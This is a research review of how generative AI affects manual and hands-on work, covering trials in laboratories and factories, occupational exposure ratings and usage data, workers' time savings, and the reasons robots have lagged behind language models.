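Hong and colleagues tested physical work more directly. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on a set of biology tasks. All of them could search the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

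Few people finished in either group, so the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The interval for the ratio of the completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with a large benefit or a large loss. The result is good evidence that a chatbot did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, but poor evidence that AI made no difference.

The comparison group also had written instructions and videos online, so the trial measured what language models add to ordinary search. The same comparison matters to a mechanic who already has an online manual.

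### Factories and workshops

*Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* (Kernan Freire, He and colleagues, 2024) describes two years of trials of digital assistants in two factories. The researchers collected comments from 40 operators and managers but did not measure output. In the last phase, 13 people tried a chatbot built on GPT-3.5. When an operator described a problem, the software searched the operating manuals and colleagues' reports of earlier faults, and the model wrote an answer from the results.

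The chatbot was aimed at diagnosis and learning. Participants expected it to help most with problems that someone on another shift had already solved, and to benefit beginners most. One participant estimated that each production-line team lost about half an hour a day to such problems. Saving all of that time would free about 6% of an eight-hour shift, but the actual saving would be smaller because someone would still have to fix the machine.

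Much of what operators knew was not in the manuals. One had restarted a stalled filling machine by pouring water over a canister. Operators said they had little time to write such tricks down, and they left much of the existing reporting system unused. Some doubted that one operator's settings would suit another's product, and one person refused to take part because they worried about being tracked.

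Participants also had difficulty describing faults. Error codes are easy to type, but some faults have no code, and participants thought pictures might work better than words for mechanical problems. GPT-3.5 could not process images. Current multimodal models can, although a photograph of a closed machine may not show the broken part.

Companies sometimes report much larger gains. BCG's *Reinventing Service Operations with AI* describes a transport company that gave its maintenance staff headsets or similar hands-free devices that showed them instructions. Maintenance became 25% faster and rework fell by 40%. However, the company was BCG's client and changed its working practices at the same time, and it is unclear whether the devices used generative AI. The figures make hands-free guidance worth testing, but they are weaker evidence than a trial would provide.

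A few prototypes try to guide people during manual work. *Proactive Conversational Assistant for a Procedural Manual Task* (2026) describes a language-model assistant that follows furniture assembly and cooking through sound and motion sensors. It offers the next step or a correction unprompted, so the user doesn't have to put down a drill to type. The researchers tested the quality of its messages, but not whether people built furniture faster. Unnecessary messages were a problem. GPT-5, used without further training, kept encouraging the user after each round of drilling. Training smaller models on the task reduced the number of irrelevant messages.

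For comparison, an older kind of AI has improved people's performance on a manual task in an experiment. In *TanCRAFT* (Mokhtar, Doorenbos and colleagues, 2026), people arranged seven puzzle pieces into the shape of an animal. The system, which uses no language model, predicts from camera video where a moving hand will put a piece and sounds a warning if the piece does not belong there. People made significantly fewer mistakes with these early warnings than with no help or with warnings after the mistake, and on average they finished fastest with the early warnings.

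The puzzle is far simpler than real assembly, and the researchers had to train the system on the shapes in advance. Still, it shows that help with the manual act has to be fast. The system updates its view of the table almost ten times a second. AI Consult takes just under three seconds on average to respond, which is fine for someone typing notes but too slow to stop someone from putting a part in the wrong place.

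### Gloves, clean rooms and expensive mistakes

Scientists are a useful test of what limits AI's use in physical work, because many already use it at their desks. Hou, Cheng and colleagues interviewed 12 people who work in laboratories or outdoors, in fields from nuclear fusion to primate research (*Beyond the Desk*, 2026). Five used AI every day. Most used it for programming, planning and writing, and seldom for the physical part of their work.

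Researchers often could not use generative AI during hands-on work. Some wore gloves covered in chemicals or sand. A fusion laboratory banned phones and laptops to prevent contamination, and a neuroscientist kept them out of the experiment room because their signals could disturb the electrodes. A researcher who observes apes and monkeys found pen and paper more reliable in the field, and worried that a bright screen or a spoken question might distract the animals.

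Others could reach it but didn't want the risk. One neuroscientist spends months training a rat and eight hours or more on an operation to implant sensors. If bad advice kills the animal, all that work is lost. A tool that saves ten minutes per operation would have to be extremely reliable to be worth using. If the training and operation take 300 hours, saving ten minutes each time would only just make up for one additional death in 1,800 operations.

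The scientists did find some uses outside desk work, mainly in planning and diagnosis. The primate researcher, who builds equipment from whatever materials are available, asked ChatGPT aloud which tool and blade would cut acrylic glass. A psychologist nearly cancelled a day of experiments because of a faulty graphics card, then used ChatGPT to work through the possible causes. Both researchers needed knowledge from outside their field, and a wrong answer would have done little harm.

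ChatGPT was less useful to a researcher whose walking robot broke down in the field, because the researcher could not describe how the robot moved. Video might help with that, but some of the scientists' skill depends on how a part feels in the hand, which neither video nor text records.

### Would newer models do better?

All four randomised studies tested models from mid-2025 or earlier, and much better ones are now available. Agweyu and colleagues warn against treating their result as a lasting measure of what AI can do. Whether a newer model would change a result depends on what went wrong.

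A newer model seems unlikely to change the recovery rate at Penda much, because experts already approved of most red warnings, officers often did not act on them, and few treatments failed. A better model might still catch more rare and serious conditions, since the review of warnings could not show which problems GPT-4o had missed. Testing this would take a far larger trial. The researchers estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital stays would require more than 100,000 patients.

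A better adviser for the Kenyan businesses could ask about an owner's finances before suggesting anything and check later whether the plan had worked. That might protect struggling owners from bad choices, though owners would still have to do the work and pay for it.

The laboratory result is the hardest to interpret. The models may have given poor instructions, the beginners may have asked poor questions, or eight weeks may have been too short to acquire the manual skill. Repeating the study with current models would test only the first explanation. To separate the other two, researchers would also need a group with an experienced teacher. If beginners with a teacher finished the tasks no more often than those with a chatbot, the tasks were probably too hard for the time available. If they finished much more often, the teacher was providing something the chatbot could not.

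Newer models have already removed some of the obstacles in the factories, because they can interpret photographs and hold spoken conversations, which GPT-3.5 could not. They still cannot retrieve a fix that nobody recorded, and phones are still unsafe to use in a clean room. Employers can address some of these remaining obstacles by giving operators paid time to write up repairs or by installing a microphone and screen that are safe to use where people work.

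## Which occupations use generative AI and how much time they save

Few researchers have run trials in hands-on jobs, so the evidence on who uses generative AI comes mostly from exposure ratings, usage records and surveys. All three put office workers well ahead of most other workers. Part of that lead comes from how researchers define exposure, and part may arise because it is hard to identify who is using the tools.

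### How raters score a task

A commonly used rating comes from *GPTs are GPTs* by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, who asked whether a large language model could cut the time a task takes by at least half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* explains the scoring. Experts on language models rated the tasks that O*NET lists for each occupation, and GPT-4 rated them separately. For some tasks, saving that much time would require extra software built around the model. The strictest score leaves these tasks out, an intermediate score gives them half weight, and the most generous counts them in full.

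Suppose a mechanic spends 15 minutes writing an estimate, and a chatbot reduces this to five minutes of checking and correcting. The time falls by two-thirds, so writing the estimate is an exposed task. Replacing a wire under the seat takes an hour, and instructions on a phone save five minutes. The time falls by only 8%, so the repair scores zero, the same as a task a chatbot can't help with at all.

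Suppose raters judge that, of a car mechanic's 30 tasks, the four purely informational ones are directly exposed and another six are exposed with extra software, such as a program that passes readings from the diagnostic tool to the model. Mechanics would then score 13%, 23% or 33%, depending on whether the version of the measure gives those six tasks no weight, half weight or full weight.

Eloundou and colleagues count a task as exposed only if AI cuts the time it takes by at least half, so their measure leaves out smaller gains. In the earlier example of a mechanic's day, a chatbot shortened diagnosis, looking things up and paperwork by 40%, which let the mechanic finish 25% more jobs. None of those tasks would count as exposed, so a mechanic could score zero despite that gain.

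In a March 2026 study, Anthropic applied the intermediate version to groups of occupations. Computer and mathematical jobs scored 94%, and office and administrative jobs 90%. Euronews (2026) lists the other groups above 50%, several of which involve face-to-face work with customers, pupils or patients: sales (62%), education and libraries (62%), healthcare practitioners (60%) and social services (51%). Construction, repair, factory production and transport are not on the list. Teachers and nurses probably score higher than builders because they plan lessons and write notes.

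### Why physical work scores low

Physical work scores low partly because of how the score is defined. Raters ask what a language model could speed up, and a language model produces text. Bricklaying gets a zero almost regardless of how good the model is, because text cannot lay bricks. The zero confirms that the task is physical but doesn't show whether bricklayers could use AI to plan a job or avoid a mistake.

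Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026), in *Where can AI be used?*, show that estimates of AI's use in physical work depend on whether robots count as AI. They sorted 13,275 AI applications by the work activity each one helps with. About 92% dealt with information and none with physical objects, because the database contains only digital tools. When they added 20.8 million robots, physical activities accounted for 12% of the market value of AI systems in use, and information activities for 72%.

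Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) similarly changes the definition by rating tasks by what present-day robots can do. Driving and warehouse jobs then become highly exposed, while nursing and general repair jobs do not. About 80% of working time in the United States is exposed to language models, robots or both. Exposure is a much looser standard than being able to replace a worker on an ordinary building site, because it includes work that robots can do only in limited settings.

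Different ratings of AI exposure tend to agree about manual trades. *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a comparison of seven measures by the Budget Lab at Yale. The measures disagreed more about highly exposed jobs but strongly agreed that plumbers had minimal exposure. This agreement is weaker evidence if most of the measures rate exposure to language software, because those measures would all overlook other kinds of AI.

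Ratings also leave out how one task affects another. The Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledges that all five ratings it uses treat an occupation as a set of independent parts. A task-by-task rating therefore counts the minutes a chatbot saves on diagnosis, but not the dismantling that a correct diagnosis avoids.

### Four official categories

In August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics sorted 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high categories of AI exposure. It combined three ratings of what AI could do with two measures based on what people had asked Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do. The bureau ranked the occupations on each measure, then took each occupation's median rank on the three ratings and its median rank on the two usage measures. An algorithm grouped occupations with similar medians. According to Nordqvist, firefighters, dental hygienists and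 housekeeping cleaners are in the low category, while web developers, customer service representatives and personal financial advisers are in the very high category.

The categories rank occupations against one another, so cleaners would stay in the low category even if AI became twice as useful in every job. The theoretical ratings also assume AI no better than that of mid-2023. Most of the sources focus on language and leave out image and video generation. This probably understates AI's usefulness to mechanics more than to accountants, because a photograph is often the easiest way to show a chatbot a physical problem.

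The measure based on Claude usage depends partly on Eloundou and colleagues' theoretical ratings, because Anthropic counts a task only if the raters judged that AI could make it more efficient. If they gave a repair task a zero, mechanics who asked Claude about it would not raise their occupation's score.

According to Fortune (2026), 30% of workers have zero exposure in Anthropic's measure, including cooks, mechanics, bartenders and dishwashers. CBS News names motorcycle mechanics among the least exposed, so the zero may not apply to car mechanics. People in an occupation with zero exposure may still use AI, because a zero can mean that raters had ruled the tasks out or that too few people asked about them.

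### Did earlier ratings predict what happened to jobs?

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared two ratings of occupations with changes in employment and pay between 2019 and 2024. Frey and Osborne's 2017 rating estimates the probability that machines could take over an occupation, and covers manual as well as office work. Microsoft researchers derived the newer rating from 200,000 Copilot conversations in 2024. It reflects how much of an occupation's work people successfully did with Copilot. Broady and colleagues matched 70 occupations from the top and bottom of the Copilot ranking to Frey and Osborne's probabilities.

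| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Copilot-based score | Change in employment, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | 0.40 | −51% |
| Cement masons and concrete finishers | 0.94 | 0.01 | +5% |
| Roofers | 0.90 | 0.01 | +5% |
| Technical writers | 0.89 | 0.38 | +9% |
| Massage therapists | 0.54 | 0.01 | −10% |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | 0.49 | −9% |
| Management analysts | 0.13 | 0.35 | +26% |

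Roofers were near the top of one rating and at the bottom of the other, and their numbers grew modestly. On average, employment rose by 8% in the occupations that Frey and Osborne considered low-risk and fell by 6% in the moderate-risk group. It fell by only 3% in the high-risk group, but that average includes fashion models, whose numbers rose by 131%. Without them, the decline would be about 6%.

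Employment over the five years grew by 4% in occupations with high Copilot-based scores and fell by 1% in those with low scores. The gap dates from 2020, when the pandemic hit low-scoring occupations harder, so it does not show a benefit of AI. From 2022 to 2024, as ChatGPT spread, employment grew by 5.7% in low-scoring occupations and by less than 2% in high-scoring ones. Pay also rose more in low-scoring occupations, by 25% over the five years compared with 22% in high-scoring ones.

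None of this isolates the effect of AI, and employment is a poor measure of productivity. A garage whose mechanics become faster may need fewer of them, or it may cut prices, attract more customers and hire more mechanics.

### What people ask about at work

Usage records show what people actually ask AI to do, rather than relying on raters' judgement. Iscenko and colleagues used Google data from 6 to 19 April 2026. Software separated work from private use, summarised the conversations and grouped similar ones. It discarded groups with fewer than ten users and matched the remaining groups to O*NET tasks. Work made up only about 14% of conversations in the Gemini app and Google's AI search.

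The table compares the types of tasks in O*NET with the types people used Google's AI for. The figures for routine cognitive tasks are the total minus the other categories.

| Kind of task | Share of all listed tasks | Share of work interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Non-routine cognitive | 35% | 65% |
| Routine cognitive | about 15% | about 21% |
| Interpersonal | 22% | about 9% |
| Manual | 28% | about 5% |

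People therefore use AI for manual tasks less than a fifth as much as they would if they used it equally for every listed task. The gap is probably wider when measured by time, because physical tasks that robots can already perform take up 34% of US working hours by Anthropic's count, and that figure excludes physical tasks that robots cannot yet do.

For 29% of occupations, Iscenko and colleagues found no task with at least 25 users worldwide. These occupations include shelf stockers, assemblers, fast-food cooks and refuse collectors, but also police officers. Some may be missing because they employ few people. But small size cannot explain why home health aides, retail salespersons and fast-food workers are among the most under-represented, since they are the three largest occupations in the United States. All three are in-person service jobs, and selling in a shop involves little heavy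 lifting, so physical work cannot be the only obstacle. Occupations with 1% higher median earnings also have over 2.5% more AI use, and a link with pay remains after accounting for education.

Even office workers use AI for far fewer tasks than the ratings suggest it could do. In the median occupation with any use, people used Google's AI for only 21% of their listed tasks. Anthropic found that Claude covered 33% of tasks in computer and mathematical jobs, compared with a theoretical 94%.

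Car mechanics are the clearest exception to the pattern. Iscenko and colleagues classify 83% of mechanics' tasks as manual, yet the sample contains over ten thousand conversations about testing vehicle components, rewiring systems and inspecting parts for wear. If 14% of the whole sample concerned work, it would contain about two million work interactions, roughly 100,000 of them on manual tasks. Car mechanics' work would then account for about a tenth of all manual use, which suggests that such use is concentrated in a few trades. Conversations about mechanics' work were also more than twice as likely as the average work conversation to involve images or other non-text media.

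People who ask a chatbot about manual tasks overwhelmingly want facts or instruction. They seldom try to hand over the whole task, whereas users do so in more than a quarter of conversations about routine cognitive tasks. "Testing a vehicle component" counts as manual because someone has to attach the probes, but the user asks the chatbot what the reading means. Much of the 5% is therefore information work within a physical task. This fits the narrower claim that generative AI speeds up information handling wherever it occurs, though the records don't show whether anyone worked faster.

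### Who is typing?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics points out that usage measures do not show whether workers in an occupation used AI on the job. The software classifies requests without data on users' job titles. It may count a driver who asks about brake pads for the family car as a mechanic if it misclassifies the repair as paid work. It may also count a plumber who asks for help with a quote as an office clerk.

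For the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) asked users about their jobs and linked the answers of about 9,700 people to a sample of their sessions. Managers made up 23% of the respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Managers seem to use Claude mostly for other kinds of work, such as writing. Builders and cooks may do the same, in which case records of tasks would understate how much these workers use AI.

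Misclassification cannot explain the whole gap, because transport, food preparation and construction were under-represented even when people reported their own occupation. Computer and mathematical workers, who hold 4% of US jobs, made up about 30% of respondents.

Anthropic's sample also left out anyone with fewer than five sessions between mid-May and early June, so it provides little evidence about occasional users. A mechanic who asked Claude one question a week would have had only three or four sessions in that time and would not appear in the results. Only 12% of the respondents were women, so the sample also provides little evidence about care work and other jobs in which most workers are women.

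Chatbot records also miss AI that employers build into other software. Iscenko and colleagues could not analyse the content of paid requests that companies' own programs send to Gemini, and they left out Google's office software. A clinical officer at Penda may never open a chatbot but use AI Consult, which checks clinicians' notes during a visit, with every patient. If hands-on workers mainly use built-in AI like this, because they don't have to type questions, the records understate their use more than that of office workers.

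### Time saved in a working week

Researchers mostly have to ask people how much time they save. Among Anthropic's respondents, 86% said they worked faster, 82% said they could do a wider range of work, and 69% said they produced better work. The sample included few mechanics or cooks, so these percentages are weak evidence about them. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report that 26% of US adults who use AI at work say a task suited to AI takes a quarter of the time or less when they use it. Among Anthropic's staff, the share was 59%.

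Such large savings on single tasks can amount to only a small share of the working week. For example, a worker who spends 5% of the week on tasks that AI shortens by three-quarters saves 3.75% of the week. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) reports a similar average saving in a Bank of Korea survey of 5,512 workers.

The survey, from May and June 2025, is especially useful for studying hands-on work because Suh and Oh recruited extra people from small occupations, such as machine operators and skilled farm workers. They then weighted the answers to match the Korean workforce. Respondents chose their main tasks from a list for their occupation and estimated how AI had changed the time each one took. For example, a worker who saved 30 minutes a day for five days would have saved 2.5 hours, or 6.25% of a 40-hour week.

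Just over half of the workers had used generative AI for their job at some point, and 37.4% had done so in the previous week. These recent users reported saving an average of 3.8% of their working time, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Averaged over all the workers, including those who did not use AI, the saving was 1.4%. About half of the users saved almost no time, while a small group reported saving more than 20%.

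Manual workers, service workers and those in elementary jobs (which require little training) used AI less and saved the least time. Professional and administrative workers reported the largest savings, 2.8% and 1.9%. These figures cannot cover the same users as the 3.8% average, because an overall average cannot be higher than every group's average. They may include people who did not use AI. The order of the occupations is therefore more trustworthy than the percentages.

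The differences between tasks were larger. Suh and Oh compared 156 tasks, each performed by at least 30 respondents. Problem-solving and data analysis took 11.8% less time with AI, and preparing educational materials took 9.8% less. Ten tasks took longer with AI, mainly ones involving physical coordination or handling customers' complaints. AI could slow down such work if people have to stop to type or correct a bad suggestion. But with as few as 30 respondents per task, a few increases would likely appear by chance even if AI had no effect on any of the ten.

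Suh and Oh also compared the time saved by physical workers and other workers who already used AI, after accounting for age, education, experience, income, occupation, industry and other characteristics. Physical workers saved 0.25 percentage points less, with a standard error of 0.56 points, so the data are compatible with anything from 1.3 points less to about 0.9 points more. This result is consistent with the low savings in manual occupations because accounting for occupation means mostly comparing physical workers with less physical colleagues in the same line of work. It leaves out much of the difference between, for example, a builder and an analyst.

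Manual workers who find a use for AI may save about as much time as anyone else. The average for all manual workers would still be low, because few of them use it. In that case, employers could raise the average by finding more uses, such as fault diagnosis. But if manual workers gain little even when they use AI regularly, wider access would achieve little. The survey cannot show which is true, partly because workers who expected no benefit would not have started using AI.

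Less experienced workers saved more time. Savings were about one percentage point smaller for each additional ten years of experience. Similarly, novices gained more in customer support.

### Saved time and output

Suh and Oh also asked users to rate their current volume of work, taking the volume before they used generative AI as 100. Time savings and changes in output were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.008. After adjustment for workers' characteristics, one extra percentage point of time saved was associated with a change in output of between −0.3 and +0.3 points. If workers had filled the saved time with equally productive work, output would have risen by about one point for each percentage point of time saved.

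Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly spent the time they saved on leisure during working hours. An office worker who finishes a report early may take a longer break, and a mechanic with no extra customers may wait for the next car. In both cases, workers produce more per hour of active work but no more per paid hour.

The correlation could be near zero even if every user had become more productive, as long as some produced more and others finished sooner. By the survey's definition, someone who uses AI to write twice as many reports in the same hours has saved no time, while someone who writes the same number in half the time has saved time but produced no more. However, 36% of users reported that their output had fallen, and many of them explained that they were not yet used to the tools.

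People also find it hard to estimate such changes. The software developers in METR's early trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. A factory worker who counts finished parts may judge output more accurately than a developer. But the machine, the material and the rest of the crew also affect the count, so the worker may find it harder to tell how much of a change is due to AI.

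Administrative registers do not rely on workers' memories, because they record what employers paid and for how many hours. The Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard used these records and ruled out all but small changes in pay or hours. This is compatible with the Korean survey, because workers who take their saved time as leisure still receive the same pay for the same hours. The Danish study covered only occupations in which AI should be useful, so it does not show whether builders or cleaners gain anything.

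Some of the missing information about hands-on work already exists in employers' records. A garage, for example, records how many hours it paid for, how many cars it repaired and which of them came back with the same fault. If a chain of garages gave a chatbot to a random half of its mechanics and compared the two groups' records, it could find out whether asking the chatbot about wiring and worn parts leads to more finished repairs. It would also need to check that the garages had enough customers to fill any time the mechanics saved.

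## Why robots have lagged behind language models

Generative AI helps a mechanic mostly with the information side of a repair. Someone still has to replace the wire under the seat, and software could do that only by controlling a robot. Robots have improved more slowly than chatbots. Researchers have blamed the nature of physical skill, a shortage of recorded movement to learn from, errors that build up over a long task, weak hardware, and the danger of acting while the surroundings keep changing. These causes overlap, and how long the lag lasts depends on which of them matter most. A company can buy more data fairly quickly, but nobody yet sells a robot hand as capable and durable as a human one.

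### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but difficult or even impossible to make them perceive and move as well as a one-year-old. This contrast, known as Moravec's paradox, has lasted. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI models for robots, notes that language models can solve olympiad mathematics problems at gold-medal level but can't write down the answer with a pencil. Fortune (2025) reported that robots capable of backflips still had trouble with stairs or a glass of water.

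Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been sensing and moving for so long that natural selection has refined the parts of the brain responsible, and they now work so smoothly that people don't notice the effort. He thought abstract reasoning was perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and that it feels hard because people are still bad at it.

A skill's age only partly explains the pattern. Erdil (2024) points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that basic communication is an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. For a skill to be hard for computers, he argues, it must also have mattered a lot for survival and reproduction. He also argues that evolution must have produced a very good learner, which each person trains during their life, rather than storing the skills themselves in the genes. The human genome holds far too little information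 to specify the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. If he is right, robots lag because their learning methods are worse than the brain's at movement, and developers have to compensate with more data.

Others doubt that there is a paradox to explain. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Tic-tac-toe is easy for both people and computers, and predicting stock prices is hard for both, but neither interests AI researchers much. If they discuss only tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, the paradox will appear to hold even if it doesn't hold for tasks in general. Narayanan's best counterexample is computer vision. Recognising objects was a standard illustration of the paradox until around 2012, when neural networks running on graphics chips became much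 better at it, even though sight is an ancient ability.

So the evolutionary story explains well why people underestimate physical work, but it is a poor guide to when machines will be able to do it. Moravec himself got the timing wrong for household robots, which he later named as the one big exception to his near-term predictions of a decade earlier (Moravec, 1998). Erdil's forecast that software engineering would be easier to automate than car repair or plumbing looks right so far, but we would expect the same order if the obstacle were a shortage of data.

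Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell, which economists call Polanyi's paradox, comes closer to explaining the gap. Language models didn't need people to spell out the rules they follow, because the models could learn from the trillions of words people had already written. But when someone scrubs a greasy pan, there is usually no record of how their arm moved. For this reason, Physical Intelligence treats Moravec's paradox as mainly a shortage of data.

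### The 100,000-year data gap

In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to measure the shortage. He calculated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images that developers use to train large models. As a rough check, someone who read 240 words a minute without stopping would read 126 million words a year, or 12.6 trillion in 100,000 years.

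Robots need recordings that combine video with their motor movements. People usually make these by teleoperation, controlling the robot from a distance and often repeating the same task hundreds of times. Goldberg put the largest such dataset in 2025 at about one year of recordings, which gives language models a 100,000-to-one advantage in training data.

Goldberg remarks that collecting the rest of the data at that rate would take 100,000 years. But companies can hire more people, so the figure is more useful as a ratio than as a forecast. In an interview with The Robot Report, *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg said that eight hours of teleoperation produces only eight hours of data. At that rate, 438,000 people working 2,000 hours each could record 100,000 years of data in a year. If they earned $20 an hour, their wages would come to about $17.5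 billion, not counting the cost of the robots. Large technology companies could afford that if they were confident the approach would work.

The table converts several collections into years of continuous recording, reading or viewing.

| Collection | Approximate size | What it lacks for training robots |
|---|---|---|
| Text and images for large models | 100,000 years | Any record of movement |
| Videos on YouTube | 35,000 years | Exact 3D motion and force |
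| Parcel-sorting robots at Ambi Robotics | 22 years | Variety of tasks |
| Xiaomi's recordings with handheld grippers | 11 years | The movements of a robot's own arm |
| Largest teleoperated dataset in 2025 | 1 year | Size and variety |

The amount of available data can grow quickly, as Xiaomi's recordings show. For *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), released in February, the Chinese electronics company collected 338 hours of data for one task and 400 for another. By July, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) had more than 100,000 hours, from homes, shops, factories, offices and outdoor spaces. That reduces Goldberg's ratio from 100,000 to about 9,000.

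Xiaomi managed this by recording mostly without robots. People carried out tasks with handheld grippers while cameras filmed them. An AI model that handles images and text then described each short clip, labelling the whole collection in about two weeks. Each hour of recording still takes an hour of a person's time, and people move a gripper differently from the way a robot's arm would. Xiaomi therefore trained its model further on about 10,000 hours of other data, most of it from its own robots.

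Nobody knows how much data a robot needs. Goldberg expects it to need more than a language model, because movement is more complex. Yet Moravec's one-year-old learned its skills in less than 9,000 hours, many of them spent asleep. A shortage of data can therefore explain the lag only if, as Erdil argues, today's models also learn less from each hour than a brain does. In that case, a better learning method could close the gap without more data.

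### Simulation, video and working robots

Developers can also get data from simulations, without paying someone to demonstrate every movement. A virtual robot can practise day and night without breaking anything. This works well for walking and even backflips, which helps explain why robots learned acrobatics before they could reliably carry a glass of water. Handling objects depends on friction, slight changes in shape, and exactly where surfaces touch. Goldberg points out that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether the robot carries the glass or drops it. Simulations still get such details wrong, so a policy (the program that turns what a robot senses into movements) that works perfectly in simulation may fail with real objects.

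Videos of people are plentiful and show real objects in real rooms. But it is hard to recover a finger's exact path in three dimensions from flat images, and the images don't record how hard the finger pressed. Video may become more useful as models improve. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that its models became able to transfer skills from human video to robots as they grew. A model that has already learned how to grasp from robot data may need the video only to learn where to apply that skill.

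Robots already in commercial use can record data as they work. According to MIT LIDS, Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has gathered 200,000 hours of data from machines that have sorted 100 million parcels. But a robot has to be good enough to sell before it can collect data this way. Most factory robots also repeat the same few movements, so a second year of their data adds little to the first. Parcels vary more, but even 200,000 hours of sorting them would teach a robot very little about other tasks, such as making a bed.

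Goldberg proposes combining learned models with conventional engineering, in which programmers use geometry and physics to build parts that they can test separately. This can make a robot reliable enough for one job, and the data from that job can then help with a similar one. The approach has worked for Goldberg's own company, Ambi, which moved from sorting parcels to stacking them. But it expands a robot's abilities one job at a time, which is slower than investors hoping for a general-purpose robot would like.

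### How small errors add up

Even a well-trained robot can fail at a long job because each step is another chance to go wrong. If each of *n* steps independently succeeds with probability *p* and the robot can't recover from a failure, the whole job succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. With 20 steps and a 99% chance of success at each, the robot completes the job only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

A robot that can recover from its failures does much better. If it notices and corrects a share *r* of them, its chance of getting past each step rises from *p* to *p* + *r*(1 − *p*).

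| Success at each step | 20 steps, no recovery | 20 steps, 90% of failures corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 98% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99.8% |

A robot that succeeds at 95% of steps but corrects most of its mistakes can finish more jobs than one that succeeds at 99% and corrects none. Some mistakes are harder to correct than others. A robot can easily pick up a dropped sock, but a dropped glass may break. A robot that doesn't detect that its gripper is empty will continue to the next step without correcting the mistake.

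Failures are rarely independent. Suppose a robot fails at everything in one home out of 100 because of the lighting, and nowhere else. Its average success rate at each step is still 99%, but it completes the whole job in 99% of homes, instead of the 82% expected if failures were independent. A laboratory that reports only the average for single steps therefore doesn't tell buyers how often the robot finishes the whole job, which is what they most need to know.

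Xiaomi's larger model succeeded less often on longer tasks. In a simulated kitchen, it completed 80% of single-step tasks, 57% of multi-step tasks it had trained on, and 32% of new multi-step tasks. Compounding errors could explain the drop from 80% to 57%. The further drop to 32% suggests that the model also had trouble combining familiar steps in an unfamiliar order.

Errors also compound when coding agents work through many steps, but the agents can easily run a test and undo a change. A robot needs a job where mistakes are similarly easy to correct. Judging by the company's totals, Ambi's machines sort about 500 parcels an hour, and they drop a few. If "a few" means three, they succeed 99.4% of the time. That is good enough because a dropped parcel usually survives and a person can put it back. The same failure rate would be unacceptable in a robot that lifts hospital patients.

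### Hands, touch and power

Software can't make up for everything a robot's body lacks. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (Brooks, 2025) is the best-known statement of this view. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the maker of Roomba vacuum cleaners, notes that most robot hands still have two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s. Engineers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but none has been strong and durable enough for ordinary industrial use.

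Brooks considers touch an even bigger obstacle. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. He describes an experiment in which a participant took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With numbed fingertips, the same person fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. The experiment shows how much people rely on touch, but it is weaker evidence that robots need it. The participant had spent a lifetime learning to handle things with working fingertips, whereas a robot could learn from the start to use other signals.

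In September 2025, Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, proposed 15 household tasks for humanoid robots. He told Scientific American (*He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*) that he had expected the hardest to take a year or more. Within about three months, Physical Intelligence's robots had completed 11 of the 15, including using a key and spreading peanut butter, without force sensors. A camera close to the fingers shows the rubber bending or the bread being squashed, and the model can estimate the force from those images. Holson said he had "wildly underestimated" what such robots could do.

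The robots' average success rate was only 52%. Their grippers also made some tasks impossible. The gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it could peel an orange only with a tool, which the rules didn't allow. Cameras can't see into some places, such as the inside of a pocket. This limit matters more for repairs than for folding laundry, because a mechanic reaching under a car seat for a connector works largely by feel. Teleoperators usually can't feel much of what the robot touches, so even their demonstrations contain little information about how hard to push.

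Mobile robots also have to carry their own power, while a language model runs in a building connected to the grid. If a battery lasted three hours and took an hour to charge, the robot could work at most 18 hours a day unless someone swapped the battery. A larger battery would last longer but add weight for the motors to move. An arm bolted to a workbench can plug into the wall, but its joints and rubber fingertips still wear out, as a mobile robot's do, and replacing them takes time and money.

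Hardware is also unlikely to become cheaper as quickly as computing has. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's argument that chips improved because engineers could keep shrinking their parts, which doesn't work for a machine that has to lift things. Brooks guesses that robots may be four times larger than they need to be, so shrinking them might eventually cut the price to a quarter, which would be a large but one-time saving.

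### Acting in real time

A chatbot can take several seconds to answer without causing problems, but a robot may be moving while its model computes a response. If the robot's hand moves at half a metre per second and the model needs a fifth of a second to respond, the hand travels 10 centimetres before it can react to anything new. Developers have made progress on this problem. Physical Intelligence published a method in June 2025 for keeping large models fast and precise despite such delays, and Xiaomi designed its February model to run in real time.

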